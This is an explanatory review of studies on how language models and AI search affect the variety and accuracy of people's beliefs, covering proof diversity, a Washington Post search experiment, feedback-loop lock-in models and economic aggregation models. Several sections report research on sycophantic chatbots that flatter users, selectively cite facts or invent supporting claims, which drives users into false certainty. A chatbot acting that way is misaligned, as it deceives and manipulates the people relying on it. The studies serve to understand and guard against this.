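A model may have learned many good answers and still give nearly everyone the same one. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, call this epistemic narrowness. One of their examples is Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes, which has at least 200 known proofs. When they asked leading models to prove it ten times each, they got only Euclid's own proof. That proof is correct, but a student who saw different proofs might learn methods that work on other problems.

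They also asked ten models to write about well-known members of various professions, and compared the names with lists on Wikipedia. In 100 attempts to write about a famous physicist, models named only about 6% of those on the list, and most often chose Einstein. All the models together covered between 2% and 24% of the names, depending on the profession. Increasing the randomness of the models' output made little difference.

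For some models and tasks, the variety that models offered by default was only about 1% of what the researchers could bring out with persistent questioning. Every model they tested produced more valid names when they asked for alternatives in follow-up questions or for several answers at once. But in the most persistent form of questioning, 22% of attempts produced no new valid name, mostly because the model repeated one that the researchers had already ruled out. One older model, Qwen 2.5, also gave many invalid names.

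This kind of narrowness is easy to escape, since it may take only one more sentence, but people have to know that there is something else to ask for. Someone who gets a correct proof has no reason to suspect that there are 199 more. A standard answer is also often what people want, but it becomes a problem when millions of students learn the same proof, even though each of them received a good answer.

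### The Washington Post experiment

The *Washington Post* tested an AI search tool on its website before launching it in November 2024. In *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed the records of 37,561 readers who searched the site between 1 October and 7 November. For 10,922 of them, an AI answer citing up to five articles appeared above the ordinary search results. The other 26,639 got only ordinary results, which came from the same archive as the AI answers.

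The researchers used software to sort the newspaper's articles into 58 topics. Each article a reader opened counted as one unit of information, divided among its topics (for example, 0.7 units about immigration and 0.3 about national politics). Each AI answer on the reader's screen also counted as one unit, divided according to the average topics of the articles it cited. The researchers called information "shared" if it was about one of the 14 topics that reached the most readers in the group without AI answers.

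The table shows the main results. The last column leaves out the AI answers and counts only the articles that people opened.

| | No AI answers | With AI answers | With AI answers, opened articles only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared information per reader (units) | 0.68 | 1.14 | 0.69 |
| Readers reached by shared information | 36.9% | 55.4% | 35.1% |
| Effective topics per reader | 4.58 | 5.55 | 4.61 |
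| Effective topics across all readers | 44.4 | 46.4 | 45.3 |
| Share of the ten most popular topics, average reader | 40.7% | 36.7% | 38.1% |

Shared information per reader rose by 69%. Each reader's information also covered more topics (measured as an effective number, using the same formula as Hill-Shannon diversity), and less of it was about the most popular ones. Shared information and the range of topics could both increase because the AI answers added to what readers saw, and the total information per reader rose by 82%. People often assume instead that a public with more in common must have narrower interests.

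Readers with AI answers also searched 29% more often, so they opened slightly more articles overall, despite opening fewer per search. Agarwal and Sen found no such increase in searching among Google users. A newspaper's readers may be more willing to keep exploring, or the *Post*'s answers may have prompted more questions.

### Does seeing an answer count as reading it?

Most of these gains depend on assuming that readers took in the AI answers shown on their screens. AI answers account for 98% of the increase in shared information. If only opened articles count, shared information hardly changed, the share of readers it reached fell slightly, and individual readers covered no more topics than before.

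The main measure gives an AI answer the same weight as an article, although the answer is much shorter. In the group that saw AI answers, those answers made up 42% of the information by this measure but only about 6% of the words. The total per reader rose by 14% when counted in words, compared with 82% by the main measure.

There is some evidence that people did read the answers. Time on search pages rose by 58%, because people searched more and spent longer on each search. When Lee and colleagues counted each answer as half an article, shared information still rose by about 35%, and readers still covered more topics. The direction of these results therefore seems fairly secure if people read a reasonable part of what appeared on their screens, but the size of the effect depends on how much one counts an answer relative to an article.

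The shift away from the most popular topics is better supported, because it also appears in the articles people opened. Its cause is unclear. Readers shown AI answers did not search for less popular topics, and the articles the AI cited covered topics about as popular as those in the ordinary results.

Another weakness of the figures for individual readers is that they include only people with at least two articles or AI answers, since one item can't show how widely someone reads. AI answers counted towards this minimum, so 61% of the readers who could see them qualified, against 30% of the others, and the two sets of qualifying readers may differ in other ways. Comparing the same number of items per reader gives a similar increase in topics but doesn't remove this problem. The figures for whole groups avoid it and show a much smaller change, from 44.4 to 46.4 effective topics.

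The groups also differed slightly before their first search, and the newspaper did not disclose exactly how it assigned people to them. Adjusting for the measured differences hardly changed the results. The 38 days included a US presidential election, but the main findings held without political topics.

A more basic limit of the *Post* experiment is that both groups searched one newspaper's archive, whose editors had already decided which stories to cover and applied the same standards to all of them. AI Overviews select from millions of websites, so they could cover more topics while sending readers to fewer publishers. The experiment also did not remove the AI answers after people had become used to them, so it can't show whether any change in reading habits would have lasted.

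### More topics but fewer claims about each

The *Post* study measured variety across topics, while Wright and colleagues measured the variety of claims within each topic. AI answers could increase the first and reduce the second. Suppose a reader of ordinary results opens one long article about a strike and learns ten claims about it. With AI answers, the same reader looks at three summaries, about the strike, a flood and an election, and learns three claims from each. If other readers see the same three claims about the strike, they also have more information in common.

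No study has yet measured both kinds of variety in the same readers, so this explanation is likely but unconfirmed. The closest evidence is in *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues, 2025), which compared Google's ordinary search with five AI search systems on 4,706 queries. The researchers used a language model to list the main ideas that came up for each query, then counted how many each system mentioned. On average, the AI systems covered 71% to 78% of the ideas, and ordinary search covered 78%.

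This is consistent with the finding that web pages contain more varied claims than AI answers do, because the researchers compared the AI answers with only the titles and short extracts on Google's first page of results. They did this because people often don't open the links. When they used the full web pages instead, ordinary search covered more ideas but also brought in more irrelevant material. So a person loses little by reading an AI answer if they would only have skimmed the results page, but could lose much more if they would have opened several of the pages.

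AI answers also hide disagreement that a list of links leaves visible. In another part of the study, the researchers used questions that a source could answer with yes, no or something in between. All ten ordinary search results gave the same answer for only 16% of these questions. An AI system combined its sources into a single answer, which was a clear yes or no about three quarters of the time. This helps when the question has a definite answer and some of the pages are wrong or irrelevant, but it may give the reader too simple a picture when experts disagree.

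However, between 9% and 27% of these answers changed within five minutes, depending on the system, even at the settings that should make a model most consistent. In one case, an AI Overview stated that the Spanish province of Soria does not border Navarre, and five minutes later it stated the opposite. Three people who ask the same system may therefore get different answers, which makes their errors a little more independent than in the example of the three sources. But this only helps if they compare answers, because each person sees a single confident answer and can't tell from it that someone else got a different one.

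Different AI systems also draw on different sources. Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Bubbles*, sent 11,000 real search queries to several systems. The 100 websites that an OpenAI model with web search cited most often overlapped by only about a quarter with those that Google showed most often. The OpenAI model cited encyclopaedias and news agencies more, and almost never cited social media, while Google's AI Overviews relied on much the same websites as its ordinary search. A society that uses several AI systems will therefore draw on a wider range of sources than one that uses only one. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that the systems' mistakes may still be less independent than one would hope, although their study tested models without web search.

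A long list of citations can make an answer look more varied than it is, because some of the variety among sources disappears when a system writes its summary. Huang and colleagues found that summaries used more of the material from Wikipedia and longer pages than from other cited sources, and less from social media and forums. This may make answers more reliable, but it also removes much of the first-hand experience that people look for on forums.

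The same study reports that AI systems with web search express less doubt. Tentative words such as "perhaps" were 60% rarer in AI Overviews than in the answers of an OpenAI model without web search. The researchers say that confident language survived, but in their figures words of certainty were also about 50% rarer. AI Overviews may use fewer words of both kinds because they are written in a clipped style. The study also compared them with another AI model rather than with the web pages, so it doesn't show that the summaries removed doubts expressed in their sources.

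### Searching for one side

Even a system with balanced sources can give people a narrow view if they ask one-sided questions. Selective exposure is psychologists' term for the preference for information that fits one's existing opinions. Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, tested whether AI search encourages this preference. They asked 115 Americans to research one of three disputed subjects, such as whether the government should provide universal health care, and then write a short essay about it.

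The researchers randomly assigned people to an ordinary search engine, a chatbot, or a chatbot that cited its sources. All three used the same balanced collection of 47 documents on each subject, and the researchers told the chatbots to stay neutral. They classified each query by whether it favoured the person's existing opinion, went against it or did neither. For example, a query about the benefits of universal health care favoured the person's opinion if they already supported universal health care.

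With the ordinary search engine, the share of queries that favoured people's own opinions was 1.5 percentage points higher than the share that went against them. The difference was 15 points with the basic chatbot and 16 with the one that gave citations. People may express their opinions more freely when they write full sentences to a chatbot than when they type keywords. Each person made only three or four queries, so the effect is about half a query per person.

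The one-sided questions did not make people's opinions more extreme, and chatbot users' essays were no more one-sided than those of people who used ordinary search. The chatbots' neutral answers may have offset the slant in the questions. But when people later read one article that agreed with them and one that didn't, chatbot users favoured the first more strongly. Their agreement with the two articles differed by about 1.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.8 for search users. These estimates are imprecise because each group had only about 40 people. The experiment took about 20 minutes, so it can't show whether the difference lasted.

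In a second experiment with 213 people, Sharma and colleagues gave some chatbots an opinion. People's questions were even more one-sided when the chatbot shared their opinion than when it was neutral. This could happen without a company planning it, because a model that learns to please its users may learn to agree with them.

The *Post* experiment would have missed this kind of narrowing. If one person reads five summaries in favour of universal health care and another reads three in favour and two against, both have spent their time on the same topic. AI search could therefore give people more topics in common while they learn different sides of each one.

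Chatbots may also narrow people's searches from the first question. *Learning by Chatting?* (2026) compared people who used ChatGPT to learn about a subject with people who used Google. ChatGPT users described starting with a narrow or specific question in 32 of their 98 entries, compared with 5 of 140 entries from Google users, though the researchers caution against treating these counts as precise measurements. People often skipped a general overview and asked for whatever seemed personally relevant. One participant reported getting a personalised guide because ChatGPT had saved information from the day before. A chatbot that remembers past conversations could therefore carry a narrow starting point into later ones.

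## The lock-in hypothesis about chatbots and their users

Chatbots learn from text that people write, and some of those people have already taken opinions from a chatbot. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this could fix false beliefs in place. A chatbot learns what people believe and repeats it to them, which makes them more confident, and the next version learns from what they write. The hypothesis is that a population in this feedback loop will eventually settle on false beliefs that contrary evidence can hardly change. The paper supports this with a mathematical model, a simulation and an analysis of real conversations. The mathematical model is the most convincing of the three, although it proves a weaker claim than the hypothesis.

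### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose someone has a cold that lasts ten days and concludes that colds usually last that long. They mention this to a chatbot, and its developers train the next version on the conversation. The new version tells the same person that colds last about ten days. They take this as a second opinion and become more confident, although both opinions are based on the same cold. If the chatbot learns from them again, it picks up their extra confidence too.

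A chatbot with millions of users repeats each person's words back less directly, but its answers still combine what its users believe, and those users then treat the answers as new evidence. Qiu and colleagues think that both users and developers make this mistake. Users see the chatbot as a neutral third party, while developers treat people's preferences as if earlier chatbots had not influenced them. Here people keep passing on their own evidence and others count it many times, unlike in an information cascade, where people stop passing it on.

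### How the model works

The model has N participants, one AI and N − 1 users, who all try to estimate an unknown number, such as how many days a cold usually lasts. In each round, every participant makes one observation that no one else sees. These observations are right on average but contain random errors.

Each participant has a private belief, which is the average of their own observations, and an aggregate belief, which combines it with what they have heard. Users tell the AI only their aggregate beliefs, and the AI tells users only its own. A belief consists of an estimate and a level of confidence. Confidence can be counted in observations, so that a confidence of 50 means being as sure as someone who has made 50 observations. (Formally it is the precision, or one divided by the variance.)

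A table called the trust matrix records how far each participant trusts each of the others. With a trust of 1, people take a report at face value. With a trust of 0.2, they treat a report backed by 50 observations as if it were backed by 10, and with a trust of 0 they ignore it. The AI trusts every user by the amount λ1, every user trusts the AI by the amount λ2, and users do not talk to one another. In each round, confidence changes as follows:

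user's confidence = own observations so far + λ2 × AI's previous confidence

AI's confidence = own observations so far + λ1 × sum of users' previous confidence

The estimates are averages with the same weights. Adding up confidence like this is correct if the reports are independent, but here each report already contains parts of the others. (In the older DeGroot model people average one another's opinions without tracking confidence, so it cannot build up in this way.)

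### When confidence runs away

Imagine that every user's confidence rises by one observation. The AI's confidence then rises by (N − 1)λ1, and a round later each user's rises by (N − 1)λ1λ2. If that product is less than 1, the extra confidence shrinks each time it goes round the loop. If it is more than 1, the extra confidence grows without limit. The threshold is therefore

(N − 1)λ1λ2 = 1

With 100 users and both trust values at 0.2, the product is 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4. Each loop takes two rounds, so confidence roughly doubles every round, while the real evidence grows by a fixed amount.

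| Round | One user's own observations | Observations by everyone | Confidence each user claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 101 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 505 | 35 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,010 | 1,019 |
| 15 | 15 | 1,515 | 39,315 |
| 20 | 20 | 2,020 | 1,048,567 |

By round 10, each user claims about as much evidence as the whole group has gathered, and by round 20 about 500 times as much. If both trust values were 0.05 instead, the product would be 0.25, and a user's confidence after 20 rounds would be only 27.

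Qiu and colleagues prove that above the threshold, the probability that people's aggregate estimates converge to the truth is zero. At or below it, the probability is one. (The published theorem uses the symbol for the private average, which approaches the truth in either case, but the proof concerns the aggregate estimate.)

Aggregate estimates go wrong because the earliest evidence has passed through the loop the most times. By round 20 in the example, evidence from the first two rounds carries three quarters of the weight in a user's estimate. All observations from round 21 onwards, however many rounds follow, will together carry about a millionth of the weight. If a new virus then made colds last longer, people's estimates would hardly move. This is belief lock-in, and it is also path-dependent, because different evidence in the first few rounds would have fixed the estimates at a different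 number.

If trust stays the same, the threshold is easier to cross with more users. With 100 users, both trust values need only exceed 0.1, and with a billion, almost any trust would seem to be enough. But Qiu and colleagues point out that people trust each member of a group less as the group grows, so a poll of 5 million people may influence someone less than a talk with five friends. Lock-in therefore depends on the total weight that the AI gives to all its users, (N − 1)λ1. If that total stays at 1 however many users there are, lock-in requires users to trust the AI more than they would trust an equally confident version of themselves. Nobody has measured these quantities for a real chatbot, so nobody knows whether one would cross the threshold.

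### How wrong the belief is, and how long it lasts

In the theorem, a false belief is any belief that isn't exactly right, even if it is very close to the truth. Suppose the length of a single cold typically differs from the average by three days. In the example with 100 users, people would end up with an estimate of the average that is typically off by about a quarter of a day, because the first few rounds already pool hundreds of observations. Someone who ignored the AI would need more than 100 colds to do as well. The more serious problem is overconfidence, since after 20 rounds each user would believe they knew the average to within about four minutes.

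The error could be much larger if the early observations shared a mistake, such as a piece of folk medicine that everyone had grown up with. The model rules this out by assuming that everyone's errors are independent.

Qiu and colleagues define lock-in as irreversible, but in their equations it lasts only as long as people trust the AI. Users always keep their private average, and in each round they combine it afresh with the AI's latest report. If they all ignored the AI for two rounds, they would return to their private averages and the AI would learn from those instead, which would remove the false confidence. Real people may find this harder because they don't keep a separate record of what they knew before they asked a chatbot. The model assumes that people go on trusting the AI and doesn't explain why they would. This is also true of an extension in the paper's appendix, which lets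 trust vary between users and over time, but only slowly and only if the total effect stays above the threshold.

### What could weaken the loop

Feedback about mistakes could weaken the loop by reducing people's trust in the AI. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes two experiments with assistants that were helpful, unhelpful or a mixture. In the first, people got feedback after each conversation, and their reliance on good and bad advice gradually diverged. In the second, 144 psychology undergraduates got no feedback, and their reliance did not change however often they used the assistant. A false belief that people can test should therefore be fragile, while one that is hard to test, such as a belief about the causes of crime, could last much longer.

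Some people will discount the AI from the start. Suppose that 90 of the 100 users ignore it and the other ten trust it at 0.8, while the AI still trusts every user at 0.2. The product for those ten is 10 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 1.6, so they and the AI still become locked in. The 90 sceptics learn the truth from their own observations, but they can't correct the other ten because users in this model never talk to one another. Other people may move away from the AI's position, as some participants did in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025). The model can't represent this because trust in it is never negative.

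Qiu and colleagues also mention fact-checking and AI abilities that do not come from people. Developers now train AI systems partly on problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics. In the paper's model, the AI already makes its own observation in every round, but the loop outweighs it, so more inconclusive evidence would not be enough to stop the loop. A conclusive check is different because once a computer has verified a proof, it doesn't matter how many users believe that the theorem is false. The hypothesis is therefore more plausible for politics, morality and everyday advice than for mathematics.

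Another way to weaken the loop is to train the AI to recognise second-hand evidence. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) tests language models trained to take account of where a report came from. In the test, simulated people repeated an AI's conclusion back to it over three rounds without adding new evidence, and a more confident AI received more of these repetitions. The AI then received fresh evidence. The training cut three measures of error by 65–77% in a Qwen model and by 79–91% in a Phi model. In the lock-in model, this would lower λ1 for second-hand reports without making the AI ignore first-hand ones. Recognising second-hand reports would be harder outside a simulation, because people rarely say which of their opinions began with a chatbot.

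### A simulation with 100 artificial users

The mathematical model deals only with numbers, so Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in words. They used a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, to play 100 users and an "authority" whom the users consulted. The topics came from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. There were four:

- whether public discourse in America has become stupider since Donald Trump was first elected
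- whether population decline is good for future generations
- whether the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* ruling on campaign spending was the worst thing to happen to American politics
- whether Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not retiring after her second cancer diagnosis

In each round, the authority read the users' opinions and gave its own, and the users then revised theirs. A larger model scored every opinion from 0 to 1. On all four topics the users converged near one end, at about 0.1 or 0.9. On the Ginsburg question they began in two camps with an average near 0.5, and after 200 rounds nearly all were around 0.9. Qiu and colleagues report the same pattern across eight runs with different topics and starting opinions.

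The instructions probably caused some of this. They required the authority to choose one of the existing opinions, so it could not offer a compromise. They also described the authority to users as an expert and limited each opinion to fewer than ten words. Users were forbidden to call the question complex, so they had to take a side.

The language model may also drift towards extremes without the loop. In *Martingale Score* (2025), He, Qiu and two colleagues tested whether models reason fairly about their own beliefs. If a reasoner is rational, its current opinion should not predict which way it will move next. The models instead tended to become surer of what they already thought, and did so more on questions from r/ChangeMyView than when forecasting events. In the forecasts, greater entrenchment went with lower accuracy. To show that the loop caused the convergence in the simulation, one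 would need to compare that simulation with one in which users reconsidered their opinions 200 times without an authority.

Real people might also have kept more of their variety. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) summarises an experiment on creative work with 879 people. Networks of only AI models started out creative but became less varied over time, while networks that mixed people and AI stayed creative and were the most varied. A simulation in which one language model plays every part leaves out whatever the people contributed.

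The simulated users also never saw new evidence about their topic, so the simulation can't show whether they would have resisted it. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge this and want future simulations to include such evidence. Their simulation shows that agents built from one language model can come to agree when they keep consulting an authority that learns from them, but not that people would do the same or that the agents' shared opinion would be hard to change.

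### Looking for the loop in real conversations

Qiu and colleagues then looked for signs of the loop in WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT's models. Its creators offered free access through a website in return for permission to share what users typed. The version Qiu and colleagues analysed has 837,989 conversations from 167,062 users over about a year. They removed 97,809 that looked like automated use.

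They used language models to list the concepts in each conversation and arranged about 5.4 million of these in a tree, with specific concepts at the tips and broader groups nearer the trunk. To measure variety, they took pairs of concepts from people's messages and found the smallest branch containing each pair. "Baptism" and "communion" might share a small branch about Christian ritual, whereas "baptism" and "income tax" might meet only at the trunk. Variety is high if most pairs meet only on large branches. The scale runs from 0, if all concepts are identical, to 1, if all are unrelated. The main analysis covers only the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

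The first prediction, that variety would fall over time, had mixed results. Across all subjects, variety fell among users of both models. On moral and political subjects, it fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. People may have moved some kinds of task from one model to the other, but the researchers doubt that this explains such a large difference.

The second prediction was that variety would start to fall faster, or rise more slowly, whenever a new version replaced an old one, because the new version had been trained on more recent human data. To test this, the researchers used a regression kink design, which fits one curve to the data before a date and another to the data after it, then checks whether the slope changes abruptly where they meet. Most other influences, such as the gradual spread of chatbots to new kinds of user, should change smoothly and leave no kink. On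 the main measure, the trend bent downwards at all three updates they could study, one of GPT-4 and two of GPT-3.5. For the later GPT-3.5 update, however, only two of the six measures of variety showed a statistically significant bend, and the estimate for one was in the opposite direction.

Finally, Qiu and colleagues followed the most active 1% of users to see whether the same people's messages became less varied after updates. All six measures showed a drop, but only two of the drops were statistically significant, and the drop in the main measure was not. One of the four non-significant drops was almost exactly zero. The six measures overlap heavily, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it might seem. Qiu and colleagues call their results early-stage evidence and say they are not certain why the drops occurred.

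### Other explanations for the drops

An update changes a model's abilities and style as well as the data behind it. People might ask a more capable model different questions, and a more cautious model might refuse some of the questions they used to ask. Either could change the trend on the date of the update without any feedback loop. To separate these explanations, someone would have to compare an update that includes new human data with one that doesn't, which only the AI companies can easily do.

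The mix of users and tasks in WildChat also changes a great deal. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) found that, in WildChat's Australian conversations, writing tasks often made up a third to a half of the monthly total until early 2024, then became less consistently dominant. A kink test still works with gradual shifts like this, but not with a sudden shift near an update.

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) give a reason to take the per-user results more seriously than the overall trends. For *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, they followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot for six months in 2024. Individuals barely changed how they used it, while usage across the population changed about three times as much, mainly because new users behaved differently from earlier ones. If the same is true of WildChat, the variety of its messages could fall without anyone's ideas narrowing. They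 also found that WildChat contains far too many expert users to represent the public, along with a lot of automated use, though the worst of it came after the period that Qiu and colleagues studied.

A different dataset points the other way. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) analysed the full ChatGPT histories of 300 people, who had requested them from OpenAI under European data protection law and then donated them. The variety of each person's topics, measured by entropy, rose from about 1.0 in May 2024 to 1.7 by mid-2025, most noticeably after a new model, GPT-4o, came out. These histories can show such changes better than WildChat can, because nearly 95% of users in a later, larger version of WildChat had only one conversation. But the variety of a person's topics doesn't show whether different people think alike about those topics.

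### From less variety to a locked-in belief

Even if updates did reduce the variety of what people type, this would not show that a false belief had become locked in. The measure counts concepts, not what people say about them. Two people who argue for and against abortion both contribute "abortion", so a bitterly divided population could score lower on variety than one that agreed about everything. What people type to a chatbot is also a poor record of what they believe, because many are asking for help with an essay or an email.

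Qiu and colleagues treat falling variety as an early warning of lock-in, which is reasonable if the loop exists. But people can also agree for good reasons, so falling variety alone is not enough to show that it does. Researchers could test this directly by asking people what they believe, showing them good evidence against it, and checking whether those who had relied more on a chatbot were harder to persuade. Qiu and colleagues suggest randomised experiments with a browser extension that changes a chatbot's replies, much as other researchers have done with Google's search results.

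### False confidence from a flattering chatbot

Max Kleiman-Weiner, who helped propose the hypothesis, has since studied a loop that needs neither a large population nor any retraining. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models a single user and a chatbot that tends to agree with them. The user is unsure whether, for example, vaccines are safe, and in each round expresses an opinion that reflects their current doubts. The chatbot has two relevant facts to choose from. Sometimes it picks one at random and reports it truthfully. The rest of the time it gives whichever reply best supports what the user has just said, even if that means making something up.

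The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of flattery, and counted how often users became at least 99% sure of the false answer. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened half the time with one that always flattered, because users became certain of whichever opinion they expressed first. When a user expresses doubts early on, the chatbot's replies support them, which makes the user more likely to express the same doubts again, even though the chatbot has no aim of its own.

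Restricting the chatbot to facts reduced the problem but did not remove it, since the chatbot could still choose which facts to mention. Warning users also helped. Users who suspected flattery and reasoned perfectly about how common it was were misled much less often, and they usually noticed if the chatbot flattered more than about 60% of the time. But moderate flattery still misled some of them. A truthful but selective chatbot fooled these wary users more often than one that made things up, probably because its bias was harder to detect.

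This partly answers the objection that sensible users would discount what an AI tells them. In the original model, people are misled because they misunderstand where the AI's information comes from. In the newer model, wary users know exactly how the chatbot might behave, and some are still misled. However, they are idealised reasoners in a simple setting and get all their new information from one chatbot. Users can also recover. An unsuspecting user who has just reached 99% confidence would need about 60 facts from an impartial source, on average, to become undecided again. That is a lot of evidence, but far less than the users in the colds example would need after 20 rounds.

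Flattery would also affect a population differently from the way Qiu and colleagues describe. They expect everyone to converge on one belief, because all users share one AI that learns from all of them. Flattering chatbots would push people further towards whatever they already suspected, so some would become certain that vaccines are safe and others that they are dangerous. The variety of beliefs might not fall, and researchers who looked for lost variety in users' conversations could miss the problem.

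## An economic model of AI retrained on the beliefs it shapes

Chatbots could also distort what a population believes without making anyone overconfident, by changing whose evidence counts. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examines this possibility with an economic model in which people learn from one another and from an AI system that learns from them. In the model, the AI can move people closer to or further from the best conclusion their evidence supports, depending on how fast developers retrain it, whose opinions it learns from and how divided the society is.

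### Learning by averaging

The model extends one that the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed in 1974. Everyone starts with an estimate of some unknown quantity. In each round, they replace it with a weighted average of their own and their contacts' latest estimates, and the weights never change. If everyone can influence everyone else, at least indirectly, the estimates normally converge to a consensus. *Opinion Exchange Dynamics* (2014), a mathematical treatment of such models, shows that this consensus is a weighted average of the initial estimates.

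Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara want to know how long colds last. From experience, Ann thinks they last 12 days, while Ben and Cara both think six. All three give Ann's estimate a weight of 0.5 and the other two estimates 0.25 each, perhaps because Ann talks the most. After one round of averaging, they all believe nine days, and their estimates don't change after that.

Their evidence is equally good, so the best estimate is the simple average, eight days. Acemoglu and colleagues call the distance between the final consensus and this average the learning gap. Here it is one day, because Ann's evidence counts for 0.50 of the consensus instead of 0.33. The gap measures how well people use the evidence they have, so a group with no gap can still be wrong if its evidence is misleading.

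### Adding an AI that learns from everyone

The AI gives everyone the same answer. It starts with a weighted average of people's original estimates, and from then on:

AI's next answer = ρ × its last answer + (1 − ρ) × weighted average of people's estimates

person's next estimate = (1 − β) × weighted average of contacts' estimates + β × AI's last answer

The training weights, α, set how much each person's opinion counts in the AI's average. They might be uneven because some people write more online. Reliance, β, is the weight people give to the AI. The refresh parameter, ρ, is the share of its last answer that the AI keeps, so a low ρ means fast retraining.

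If β and ρ are both 0.5 and the training weights are equal, the AI's first answer is eight days, while the three people have agreed on nine after talking to each other. The AI and the group then each move halfway towards the other's answer, and they settle at 8.5. If Ann's training weight is 0.8 and the others' are 0.1, the AI starts at 10.8 days and raises the consensus.

| | Ann's share of the consensus | Consensus | Learning gap |
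|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.50 | 9 days | 1 day |
| AI with even training weights | 0.42 | 8.5 days | 0.5 days |
| AI with weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.65 | 9.9 days | 1.9 days |

The AI with even weights helps only because it surveyed the three people before they talked. If it had surveyed them one round later, all three would have answered nine days, and the AI would have changed nothing, whatever its training weights. Real AI systems learn mostly from people who have already influenced one another, so the model gives its AI a better start than real systems usually get.

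### Why fast retraining is fragile

For their main results, Acemoglu and colleagues model a society with a majority and a minority, in which people talk mostly to their own group. Without AI, the majority's evidence counts for too much, because people in a larger group have more contacts.

Developers rarely know exactly who talks to whom or who relies on the AI, so the researchers ask whether one set of training weights could reduce the learning gap in every society within a range. They prove that such weights exist only if ρ is above some threshold, which is at least 0.5. Below that threshold, where retraining is faster, every choice of weights makes some of these societies worse off than they would be without AI.

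The same equations show why. Suppose the majority is two thirds of the population, and people are 40 times as likely to be in contact with a given member of their own group as with a given member of the other. The majority's evidence should count for 67% of the consensus, but without AI it counts for 79%. The table shows the majority's share in two extreme cases with an AI that gives every person's opinion equal weight.

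| | AI keeps 10% of its last answer | AI keeps 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Majority relies on the AI completely, minority ignores it | 23% | 63% |
| Majority ignores the AI, minority relies on it completely | 96% | 77% |

People who ignore the AI keep their opinions, but the AI still learns from them and passes those opinions to everyone who relies on it. A group can therefore gain influence by not using the AI. With fast retraining, for the AI to be better than no AI, the majority must get between 92% and 97% of the training weight if only the majority uses it. If only the minority uses it, the majority must get between 3% and 10%, so no single weighting works in both cases. With slow retraining, the AI mostly keeps repeating its first survey, so who uses it matters much less.

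This test is demanding because it covers every level of reliance, from almost none to almost total, and includes very segregated societies (though the researchers say their exact conditions on segregation are stricter than necessary). An appendix shows that if developers know the society, some training weights always help. The result is therefore more a warning about choosing weights without that knowledge than a limit on what AI can do. Companies can measure who uses their products, but they know much less about who talks to whom.

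Whether retraining counts as fast also depends on the subject, because a round in the economic model is one exchange of opinions between people. A language model retrained twice a year is slow compared with the spread of a rumour, but perhaps not compared with attitudes that change over decades. AI search can pick up new web pages without retraining, so it probably behaves more like the fast version.

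### Whose opinions the AI learns from

If both groups rely on the AI equally, the majority's share of the consensus always lies between what it would be without AI and the majority's share of the training weight. This explains two more of the paper's results.

The first concerns an AI that gives the majority too much weight. When the majority is two thirds of the population, its share without AI cannot exceed 80%, however segregated the society is. An AI that gives it more than 80% of the training weight therefore makes things worse, and the learning gap grows as segregation increases.

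Giving extra weight to the minority can backfire. Suppose the AI gives the majority only 40% of the training weight, people give the AI a tenth of their attention, and ρ is 0.5. The majority's share should again be 67%.

| How much likelier contact is within a group | Majority's share without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 67% | 62% |
| 5 times | 76% | 66% |
| 40 times | 79% | 53% |

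In a society without segregation, there is no bias to correct, so the AI introduces one. At moderate segregation, the two biases nearly cancel out. When the groups hardly talk to each other, the AI becomes the main link between them, so its training weights largely determine the outcome and it overcorrects. Adding data from an under-represented group to the same product could therefore help in one country and do harm in another.

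### One global system or several local ones

The researchers also compare a single AI with specialised, or local, ones. This version has two topics, and each group has first-hand evidence about only one of them. For example, farmers might know about soil and nurses about hospitals. Each local system learns about its topic only from the group with that evidence, and that group relies on the system more than the other group does. The researchers prove that local systems then reduce the learning gap on both topics, whatever the retraining speed.

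They also prove that replacing the local systems with one global system makes learning worse on at least one topic. The global system uses the same training weights for both topics, so the farmers have the same share of influence over beliefs about soil and about hospitals. If that share is 76%, beliefs about soil are 24 percentage points short of relying fully on the farmers, and beliefs about hospitals are 76 points short of relying fully on the nurses. The two shortfalls always add up to 100 points, so reducing one increases the other. Local systems don't have this trade-off, and their shortfalls always add up to less than 100.

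The theorem depends heavily on two assumptions. First, people in the model who know nothing about a topic start with an estimate of zero, which others then average in as if it were evidence, whereas real people can say they don't know. Second, the global system cannot vary its sources by topic. Real AI search can cite hospitals on health and farming colleges on soil, which would make a single product behave more like several local systems. The theorem therefore supports choosing sources topic by topic more than it supports breaking up AI companies.

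### Why early evidence counts for ever

In this model, Ann's first estimate never loses influence. With the skewed training weights, it accounts for 65% of everyone's estimate after ten rounds, and still does after a million. Even if all three stopped using the AI once they agreed, they would have no reason to move from 9.9 days. In Qiu and colleagues' model, new evidence keeps arriving, so people who ignored the AI would return to their own observations.

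The consensus is permanent because the model assumes that nobody learns anything new after the start. It would be permanent even without the AI, which only changes whose early evidence has a lasting influence. The model also has no measure of confidence, so it can't show whether Ann, Ben and Cara would resist new evidence if they got some. It therefore describes a lasting consensus rather than belief lock-in.

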